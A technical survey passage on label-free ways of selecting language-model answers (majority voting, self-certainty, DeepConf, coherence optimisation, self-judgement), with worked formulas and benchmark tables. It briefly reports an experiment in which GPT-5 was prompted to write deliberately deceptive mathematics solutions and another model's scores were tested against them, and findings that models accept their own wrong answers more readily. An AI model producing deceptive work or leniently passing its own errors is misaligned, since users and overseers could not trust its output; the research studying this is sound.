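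Scale is also a problem, because ε² compares the proxy score directly with quality, but an average log-probability is a negative number with no natural relation to correctness. The percentiles that Aminian and colleagues use partly solve this, since a score's percentile can be calculated from unlabelled samples, but measuring how far those percentiles are from the true ones still takes labels.

A small labelled set can help detect common errors. If a scorer favours a misconception that appears in 40% of outputs, checking a few dozen outputs will usually reveal it. Rare errors are much harder to find. If the scorer is badly wrong on one output in 10,000, a labelled sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing such an output, while a pool of 10,000 candidates has about a 63% chance.

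## Mathematical results on scores a model derives from itself

Selecting among a model's answers by the model's own scores often improves accuracy, even though nothing outside the model indicates which answers are right. This improvement occurs despite the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that re-ranking a model's outputs, or retraining the model on them, cannot create information that was not already in the model.

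### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain self-improvement in terms of computation. A language model can quickly calculate the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

For example, suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with A and ends with a 6% answer. If the model instead draws ten samples and returns the most probable one, it finds the 36% answer about 99% of the time. The extra computation only finds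 the answer that was already most probable under the model.

Huang and colleagues use *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model's outputs towards those with a higher score, where the score is derived from the model itself. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it returns the most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ. Best-of-n selection approximates sharpening when the model is used, and training can build it into the model.

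The number of samples needed depends on coverage. If the most probable response has probability π, ln(1/ρ)/π samples are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − ρ. For a 95% chance, that is about 300 samples when π is 1%, and about three million when π is one in a million. The average of 1/π over prompts is the coverage coefficient, which is the C of the previous section with the most probable response as the comparator. For long texts π can be tiny, so Huang and colleagues also prove a version that replaces π with the combined probability of all near-best responses, such as those at least half as probable as the top one.

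These results show when selection finds the most probable response, but they don't address whether that response is correct. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most probable response is a useful one. They tested the assumption with seven models on six reasoning and knowledge tasks, selecting by log-probability from up to 50 samples. Selection beat a single sample at temperature 1 in every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding, a stronger baseline, in many combinations but not all. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases accuracy then fell. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases the score favoured short responses, which left out the reasoning the model needed to answer correctly.

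The most probable text also doesn't always contain the most probable answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through 400 different derivations, each with a probability of 0.1%, and reaches a wrong answer through one memorised text with a probability of 1%. The log-probability score is highest for the memorised text, although the model gives the right answer 40% of the time. A majority vote avoids this error because it adds up the probability of all responses that share a final answer. In the same experiments, majority voting generally improved accuracy more than selecting by log-probability did.

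### The limit of a majority vote

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 35% of the time, with the other 25% spread over many answers, accuracy tends to 100% as the number of samples n grows. If those shares are instead 30% for the right answer and 45% for the most common wrong one, accuracy tends to zero. The table gives approximate accuracy at finite values of n.

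| Votes | Right 40%, wrong 35% | Right 30%, wrong 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 57% | 29% |
| 100 | 72% | 4% |
| 800 | 95% | Under 0.001% |

The vote converges faster in the second case because the margin is 15 points instead of 5. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over n samples misses the most common answer with probability at most (k − 1)·exp(−nγ²/2), where γ is the margin between the two most common answers and k is the number of possible answers. The required number of votes therefore grows with 1/γ², so halving the margin quadruples it. The bound is conservative. With three possible answers and a 5-point margin, it takes about 2,950 votes to guarantee a 95% chance of picking the most common answer, while the normal approximation behind the table gives about 800.

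A majority vote can select the right answer even when fewer than half of the samples give it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined 256 samples from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time and the vote about 45%. The model's success rate exceeded one half on only 20% of the problems, but on many of the others the wrong answers were scattered, so a right answer with a modest share still came first. The vote stopped improving at around 64 samples. At least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, leaving a gap of 43 percentage points that a majority vote could not close with any number of samples.

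### Why average accuracy can rise and then fall

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that average accuracy on a benchmark can rise and then fall as more samples are taken, because the benchmark contains both questions on which voting accuracy tends to 100% and questions on which it tends to zero. In the paper's simplest model, every question has two possible answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an 85% chance that a single sample is right, and half are hard, with a 40% chance.

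| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2.0% | 51.0% |

Easy questions improve quickly and then have no room left, while hard ones keep getting worse. In general, let α be the share of easy questions, and let p₁ and p₂ be the single-sample success rates on easy and hard questions. Going from 2M − 1 votes to 2M + 1 changes average accuracy in proportion to

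α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]ᴹ − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]ᴹ.

Accuracy rises first if this is positive at M = 1. It later falls if p₁ + p₂ > 1, because p₁ is then further from one half than p₂ is, and the first term shrinks faster. If p₁ + p₂ < 1, accuracy can instead fall and then recover. (The theorem as published misstates the conditions for these patterns, but the formula above, which comes from its proof, is correct.)

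Chen and colleagues observed the rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions, using up to 1,000 votes. On one hard question, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time.

Using fewer votes limits this loss but does not remove its cause. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) notes that taking fewer samples changes the variance of the vote but leaves the most common answer wrong. Ideally, software would vote only on questions where voting helps, but it would have to recognise them without labels. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this with two families of small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of votes for each question, with the answers known, would have raised accuracy 14 to 17 points above a single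 sample, though part of that gain comes from fitting the choice to the same data. Label-free rules based on agreement or entropy changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always using 64 votes.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can also judge its candidates one at a time, which may add something that counting votes does not. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much this adds with the *generation–verification gap*, which is the average quality of a model's outputs after reweighting them by a verifier's scores, minus their average quality before.

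The simplest verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that it accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among accepted answers, the share that is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 40%, a = 80% and b = 40%, this is 57%, so the gap is 17 points. If a and b are equal, the gap is zero, even if the verifier accepts 95% of right answers. With graded scores, the gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with quality among the model's answers to each prompt. A model that is nearly always right has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left. In this example it is 17/60, or about 29%.

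Some problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. Sudoku is the standard example, since a completed grid is easy to check but a large puzzle can be very hard to solve. Song and colleagues gave 288 small Sudoku puzzles to Qwen-2 models of four sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgements raised this to about 25.8%. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing, so even a simple checking procedure can be too hard for a particular model to carry out.

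Trivia questions are different, because someone who does not know a fact usually cannot check it either. On a set of real search questions, the same four models had gaps below one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. In school mathematics, the smallest models also gained little or nothing, but medium-sized and large models gained when verification included written reasoning. For some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

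In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew when they used a stronger verifier and shrank when they used a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to detect. A better model therefore does not necessarily have a larger gap on its own answers, because it is better at both generating and verifying. The reported figures also somewhat favour self-judgement, because they use the acceptance thresholds that worked best, and finding those thresholds required known answers.

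### Coherence across many questions

The scores so far treat each question separately. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study a score for a whole set of answers to different questions. The *coherence* of such a set is the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to all of the answers. It equals the log-probability of the first answer, plus that of the second answer given the first, and so on through the set. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the same total whatever the order of the answers, but real language models do so only approximately.

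Their example has two questions, which sauce to use on burgers and which to use on fries. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. If each question is considered separately, mustard (0.35) beats mayonnaise (0.3) on burgers, and ketchup beats mayonnaise on fries with the same probabilities. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

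Without the minus sign, these figures are the number of bits needed to describe each pair of answers in an ideal code based on the model's probabilities. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description. Statisticians have long used description length as a *regulariser*, a penalty on complicated explanations that might fit a few labelled examples by chance. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type. Suppose someone checks N randomly chosen questions against known answers. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

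√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where L is the description length in bits. If L is 100, N is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the limit is 32 percentage points. With 10,000 labelled questions, it is about 10 points.

This guarantee concerns learning from some labels and guarantees nothing when N is zero. Qiu and colleagues argue that information from labels enters earlier, through the *prior*, the model that supplies the probabilities. They prove that a certain lower limit on worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that generates the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. They also conjecture that maximising coherence under such a prior, with no separate term for labelled accuracy, is equivalent to regularised learning with labels if the number of unlabelled questions is right.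 A fully label-free method needs this conjecture to hold, but they support it with a heuristic argument, not a proof. They acknowledge that a method with the best lower limit need not be the most accurate, and they did not compare theirs with other regularisers.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers with an algorithm that repeatedly picks some questions and draws new answers to them, using current answers to other questions as examples in the prompt. ICM, a labelling algorithm, maximises a closely related score. On sets of 100 grade-school mathematics questions, 40 rounds raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires known answers, and picking the highest of 40 noisy results inflates the figure. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on this benchmark with different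 prompting, so the search may have mostly recovered an ability that a better prompt would also have elicited. Qiu and colleagues also saw over-optimisation. After many rounds, some responses became unnatural to read, and early versions of the algorithm sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers.

### Whether self-derived scores can track truth

The argument that these scores only amplify what a model already believes starts from the misconceptions described earlier. If a model gives answer A 45% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and also rates A more highly, it could produce the same numbers whether A or B is true. A selector that uses only these numbers must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases, however many samples it has.

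Requiring consistency does not solve the problem by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) studied a method that looks for knowledge in a model's activations without labels. It trains a small classifier so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation are confident and add up to 1. They proved that a classifier can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, it could assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest.

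The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods then often sorted the prompts by the added word, and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion. These methods read activations rather than choose among sampled answers, but the same difficulty applies, because many things besides truth can make a set of judgements consistent.

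The best reply is that a pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it accurate, so its beliefs are not arbitrary, and there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right. This fits Bay and Yearick's results, in which the right answer was often the most common one without having a majority. Qiu and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that coherence could lead to a consistent but false view, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that most false views fit badly with everything else the model has learned.

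Qiu and colleagues also report an experiment in which comparison across questions helped. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to advanced mathematics problems. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions made one another more probable. Because GPT-5 was prompted to deceive and a different model did the scoring, the result is only indirect evidence about a model's sincere mistakes. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior contains enough information to single out the truth.

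The reply therefore implies that self-derived scores are likely to help on many questions, but are not guaranteed to help on any particular one. Both sides can agree that selection amplifies the model's existing belief, but they differ on how often that belief is correct.

### How shared errors decide the outcome

Using a verifier to remove some candidates before a majority vote can make the right answer win, but only if the verifier rejects enough of the samples with the most common wrong answer. In the earlier example, the right answer has 30% of the samples and the most common wrong answer has 45%. If the verifier accepts the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time, their shares of the original pool become 24% and 18%. The right answer now leads, and accuracy tends to 100% as the number of samples grows. If the verifier instead accepts the wrong answer 60% of the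 time, the shares are 24% and 27%, and accuracy still tends to zero.

In this example, the verifier must accept the right answer more than 1.5 times as often as the most common wrong one. Its ability to detect rarer mistakes hardly matters, because those answers would not win the vote anyway. A verifier can therefore perform well on average and still fail on the questions where the vote is wrong.

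There is evidence that models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without seeing which model had written each one. A model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own mathematical solutions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were also more likely to accept their own correct steps. This partly offsets the harm, because selection depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect work.

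Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report that a model that misses its own errors can catch them when given a reference solution. Such a model can compare two solutions well enough, but it lacks a source of information that does not share its mistake. A reference solution is such a source, but it is also a label, so a label-free score cannot use it.

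A different model may supply some of that information, but models often make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a panel of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges under the standard formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. At that correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel equivalent to three independent ones.

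## Benchmarks with known answers: confidence, agreement and self-judgement

Researchers can use benchmarks with answer keys to measure how often a model's own errors cause a score from the same model to pick a wrong answer. The score is used to pick a candidate without the key, and researchers then check that candidate against the key. When several scores rank the same pool of candidates, differences in accuracy come from the scores, not the sampling. Selection helps if it is more accurate than choosing a candidate at random. A majority vote is a harder baseline to beat, and it takes almost no extra computation once the candidates exist.

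### Average log-probability

For an answer with m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, the average log-probability is

(1/m) Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens).

Dividing by m removes the plain sum's bias towards short answers but can favour long ones instead. Suppose a 20-token answer averages −0.5 per token, and the model then repeats itself for another 80 tokens, which are easy to predict and average −0.05. The repetition lowers the sum from −10 to −14 but raises the average from −0.5 to −0.14.

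Kang and colleagues found this bias in 64 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the model, where longer responses tended to score higher. On another benchmark, the score favoured responses with no final answer. The cause is similar, since many of those responses were repetitive or never reached a conclusion. Software can discard such responses when the answer should appear in a known place, and Kang and colleagues did this before comparing scores. Even so, selection by average log-probability stopped improving or got worse beyond 16 candidates.

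### Self-certainty

For a vocabulary of V tokens, the self-certainty of an answer is

−(1/(mV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | prompt and earlier tokens)),

where i runs over the m positions in the answer and j over the vocabulary. At each position, this is the KL divergence KL(U‖P), where U gives every token the same probability and P is the model's distribution. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few.

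Here is the calculation for a three-token answer from a model whose whole vocabulary is three tokens:

| Position | Probabilities of the three tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 1.06 |

The answer's self-certainty is the average, 0.55. The most likely token has the same probability at positions 1 and 3, but position 3 scores twice as high because its least likely token is much less likely. In a real vocabulary, almost every token is very unlikely at any position, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the model sets the probabilities of tokens it would hardly ever write. The token the model draws has no effect on the score at that position. If it drew the second token at position 1, the log-probability there would be −2.30 instead of −0.22, but the self-certainty would still be 0.51.

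In the LiveBench-Math test, self-certainty had no clear relationship with response length, and it was the only confidence score that kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics (MATH), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and predicting the output of short Python programs (CRUXEval). The first row gives the accuracy from choosing the first response with a readable answer.

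| Method | MATH, n = 8 | MATH, n = 64 | GSM8K, n = 8 | GSM8K, n = 64 | CRUXEval, n = 8 | CRUXEval, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 49.08 | 49.09 | 82.08 | 82.08 | 42.93 | 42.93 |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 | 87.32 | 88.90 | 45.38 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 | 89.42 | 90.99 | 47.58 | 50.42 |

Selecting by self-certainty is clearly better than not selecting, but on all three benchmarks it was less accurate with 64 candidates than majority voting was with eight. Majority voting also did better with newer models. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses per question from five open models, using two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Averaged across these models and question sets, majority voting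 was right 78.71% of the time, and choosing the response with the highest self-certainty was right 73.85% of the time.

### Borda voting

Kang and colleagues use a weighted vote that combines the agreement measured by a plain vote with the confidence otherwise used to pick a single response. They rank the n responses by confidence and give each a weight of (n − rank + 1)ᵖ. This is a version of the Borda count, an election rule in which voters rank the candidates.

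Suppose five responses, from most to least certain, give the answers A, A, B, B and B. A majority vote returns B. At p = 1 the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so A wins 9 to 6. At p = 0.3 the weights range only from about 1.6 to 1, so B wins 3.6 to 3.1.

On MATH with 64 candidates, Borda voting at p = 1.2 reached 64.10% accuracy, compared with 63.40% for a majority vote. With eight candidates, its best result was 59.08%, at p = 0.5, compared with 58.60%. Both gains are under one percentage point, and they depend on p. At p = 2, accuracy with 64 candidates was 60.02%, well below the majority vote.

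Kang and colleagues used labels to find the best values of p. For other cases, they suggest a rule of thumb of p = 0.3 for up to 16 candidates and p = 1.2 for 32 or more, but warn that the best value may vary with the model and the questions. Zhou and colleagues also used p = 1.2 in their comparison, where Borda voting reached 79.63%, again just under one percentage point above the majority vote. This result is better evidence for the rule of thumb because the models and two of the three benchmarks were more recent than those used to develop it.

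A different way of combining the two signals reduced accuracy. Kang and colleagues averaged self-certainty over all the candidates that shared an answer and returned the answer with the highest average. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.92% with eight candidates to 32.94% with 64, both below the 49% from taking the first readable answer.

The likely reason is that an average ignores the number of votes. If 30 candidates give one answer with an average certainty of 10, and a single candidate gives another answer with a certainty of 11, the single candidate wins. A larger pool contains more of these one-off answers, most of them wrong, and the highest certainty among them is higher. Adding up the certainties instead of averaging them takes the number of votes into account. With the same 64 candidates and scores, the sum reached 63.51%.

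### Deep Think with Confidence

An average over a whole response can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure confidence over parts of a response instead. Their method, DeepConf, has four steps:

1. At each position, take the k most likely next tokens and compute −(1/k) Σ log p. This is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other k − 1 tokens then have very little.
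2. Average this over part of the response. "Tail confidence" uses the last 2,048 tokens. Another version uses the least confident tenth of all the 2,048-token windows.
3. Keep only the most confident 10% or 90% of the responses.
4. Hold a vote among these, with each response weighted by its confidence.

Each of the 64 trials used 512 responses per problem, drawn at random from the 4,096 generated. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the largest gains and losses. HMMT and BRUMO are university-run mathematics contests.

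| Model and contest | Single response | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the votes by average confidence, without discarding any responses, never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so the large changes come from the filter. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is about four problems, the rise to 99.9% is less than one, and the fall for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT is slightly more than one. Repeating the trials reduces the noise from sampling responses, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

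Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to high confidence in wrong answers, which they call a key limitation. Keeping 90% of the responses is safer, but most of the gains disappear. A user without labels cannot tell which setting suits a new task.

Later tests of DeepConf were less favourable. In Zhou and colleagues' test with 256 responses, keeping the top 10% ranked by tail confidence beat a majority vote by 0.58 points on average, while keeping the top 10% ranked by confidence in their least confident windows scored 1.20 points below it. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports much larger losses. On BRUMO 2025 with its smallest computing budget, a majority vote scored 66.9%, while the two filters that kept the top 10% scored about 29% and 30%. The versions that kept 90% came within about three points of the majority vote.

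DeepConf can also save computation by abandoning responses early. It sets a confidence threshold from 16 complete responses, then cuts off any later response whose confidence over a window falls below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weight. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a 512-response vote, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote.

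However, a plain vote over fewer responses can save as much compute. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a plain vote over 32 responses reached 78.27% with 12.5% of the compute of a 256-response vote, while the aggressive version of early stopping reached 76.89% with 17.6%.

### Easy questions and right answers

A confidence score can be high because the question is easy or because this particular answer is right. Only information about the particular answer helps best-of-n selection, since all the candidates answer the same question.

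Researchers often measure a score by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Whether a second candidate helps depends on this probability for answers to the same question. Many evaluations instead pool the answers to all the questions, which can be very misleading. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1, while on the hard question, one response is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, even though the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones on either question.

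Real scores show much the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues examined 512 responses per question from each of the five models. One of their scores was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens. Its AUROC was 0.799 when they pooled all the questions and 0.583 when they compared only answers to the same question. In over 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers behind the pooled figure, the two answers were to different questions.

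Self-certainty had an average within-question AUROC of 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, to 0.672 for Qwen3-8B. Scores based on the entropy of the next-token distribution, or on the probability of its most likely token, had an average AUROC of only about 0.53.

Self-certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking answers to the same question. Its success rate on pairs of questions was 0.733. Part of this advantage comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which count only in the comparison between questions. Without them, the advantage was no longer statistically clear for self-certainty, though it remained for the two weaker scores.

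Confidence also reflects features of the text that have little to do with correctness. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation got higher confidence than ordinary words in all five models. So did the later tokens of a multi-token word, probably because the first token makes the rest easy to predict. Two equally sound answers can therefore get different scores if one has more formulas.

Confidence is most informative near the end of a response. Over the first few hundred tokens, it was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while over the final 5% it gave an average AUROC of 0.651. When Zhou and colleagues used only the last 500 tokens for a Borda vote, accuracy was 79.71%, one point above the majority vote.

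Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic of an answer at all. They drew ten responses per question from three small models on five reasoning benchmarks, then damaged the connections between the steps before calculating the scores. In separate tests, they shuffled the sentences, scored each step as if the model had not seen the earlier ones, and used a model with only half a billion parameters to calculate the scores. The original responses stayed the same, so only the selection could change.

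Accuracy usually changed little and sometimes improved, although it fell considerably for some combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's text and tables give different figures, so only the general pattern is reliable. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly measure local fluency and familiar formats. Their tests with paraphrased and shortened responses are weaker evidence for this, because they cover only one model on one benchmark, where selection was already right about 95% of the time. They also propose a score that subtracts the fluency of isolated steps from ordinary self-certainty. They say it selects better, but in their table it does slightly worse on all five benchmarks when the responses are intact.

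### Agreement among answers

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning in 2022. It is still the standard baseline, but it converges on a wrong answer when that is the model's most common answer.

*Universal self-consistency* (2023) puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others, so software does not need to be able to match the answers. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, used for translation and similar tasks, replaces the model's judgement with a numerical measure of similarity.

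Kang and colleagues tested universal self-consistency with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 87.32% with eight candidates to 85.65% with 64, while that of a majority vote rose from 89.42% to 90.99%. On CRUXEval, the accuracy of universal self-consistency fell from 43.78% to 41.25%, below the 42.93% from taking the first readable answer. The test favoured the method, because the software substituted the first valid response whenever the model failed to choose one with a readable answer.

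One probable cause is the length of the prompt, since the model has to compare 64 complete solutions at once. On some benchmarks, over 20% of the prompts were too long for it to process. The model's ability also matters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, universal self-consistency did worse than a single greedy answer with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but did better with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code.

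A majority vote also ignores how each response reached its answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) uses this information in a system where voters can pass votes to one another. The paper divides 128 responses per question from Qwen3-1.7B into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer and keeps more of its vote when its eight responses agree. It passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by a separate embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared.

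Sakai and colleagues work out when this overturns the majority in a simplified case with two answers. Suppose k of the n groups back answer A and m back answer B, with k at least as large as m. Let r be the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept in each camp, and let λ be the share of those passed votes that goes to the other camp. Then B wins if

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

On one philosophy question, ten groups gave a wrong answer and six gave the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning, so more than half of their spare votes went to the six. The left side was 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, so the right answer won. But the formula does not depend on which answer is right. On an engineering question with a seven–seven split, the wrong answer won because the groups that gave it agreed more among themselves.

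Delegation answered 42.21% of 12,032 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40.71% for a majority of the groups. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. At least one group was right on 44.68% of them, so delegation closed over a third of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that upper limit. Some of this gain may come from ties, which the majority baseline counts as wrong and delegation can resolve. Delegation needs an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model that answers the questions.

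### Agreement and tests for code

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, but software can run them and compare their outputs. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task, and all eight are run on the same inputs. If five produce identical outputs, the system can treat this as a majority vote and return one of those five. The inputs don't need known correct outputs, so the base model can write them itself.

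With self-written tests, the model also writes the output it expects for each input, and a program's score is the number of tests it passes. Some of these tests will be wrong. One remedy is to group programs that pass the same tests and score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A group of five programs that pass the same four tests then scores 20, while a lone program that passes six tests scores 6.

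Running code adds information that token probabilities lack, because a program can crash even when the model gave it a high probability. But it doesn't protect against misinterpreting the task. If the model misreads the task and sorts a list in descending order when the user wants ascending order, its programs and its tests can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

Confidence scores are an alternative when running the code is impractical. On LiveCodeBench, selecting by self-certainty gave better programs than greedy decoding with both the Llama and the Qwen model, and the results improved as the number of candidates grew.

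### Asking the model whether an answer is right

Developers often have a model judge a candidate answer by asking it whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "True", which many papers call P(True).

Sakai and colleagues tested P(True) in their MMLU-Pro experiment and got an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Of the quarter of answers with the highest P(True), 32.1% were right, compared with 35.4% of all answers, so choosing by this score would have been worse than choosing at random from the whole set. Averaging the score over a group's eight responses raised the AUROC to 0.61, while agreement within the group had an AUROC of 0.70.

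These figures pool all the questions, so they do not directly measure selection among answers to one question. The setting was also difficult, because Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model and a sampling temperature of 1.5 makes its text unusually erratic. Sakai and colleagues regard the result as specific to this model and setting. Still, agreement was a much better signal in the same experiment, and it needed no extra prompts.

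Larger judges that write out their reasoning do better, but giving them more candidates does not necessarily help. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had several models write a critique of each mathematics solution and then answer "Is the solving process correct?" The score was again the probability of "True". The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the judge picked from pools of different sizes.

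| Prompted judge | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.2 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with long reasoning | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

With 500 problems, changes of two or three points are weak evidence of a trend, so these results are essentially flat. The differences between judges are much larger and do not follow model size. The 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length beat the 24-billion-parameter one by about 20 points. All the judges scored the same candidates, so the experiment mainly tests prompted judging in general, not models judging their own work. Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier on labelled solutions and let it run code. It improved from 73.8% to 79.0% over the same range, which shows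 that the larger pools did contain better answers.

Another option is to ask the judge the same question several times and take the most common verdict. In *SCOPE* (2026), a study of AI judges that compare two answers, a vote over five verdicts was 7 to 10 points more accurate than the paper's own method. But the level of agreement was not a useful guide to which verdicts were correct. In five of six tests, its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.5 or lower, so unanimous verdicts were no more reliable than split ones.

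### Long agent tasks

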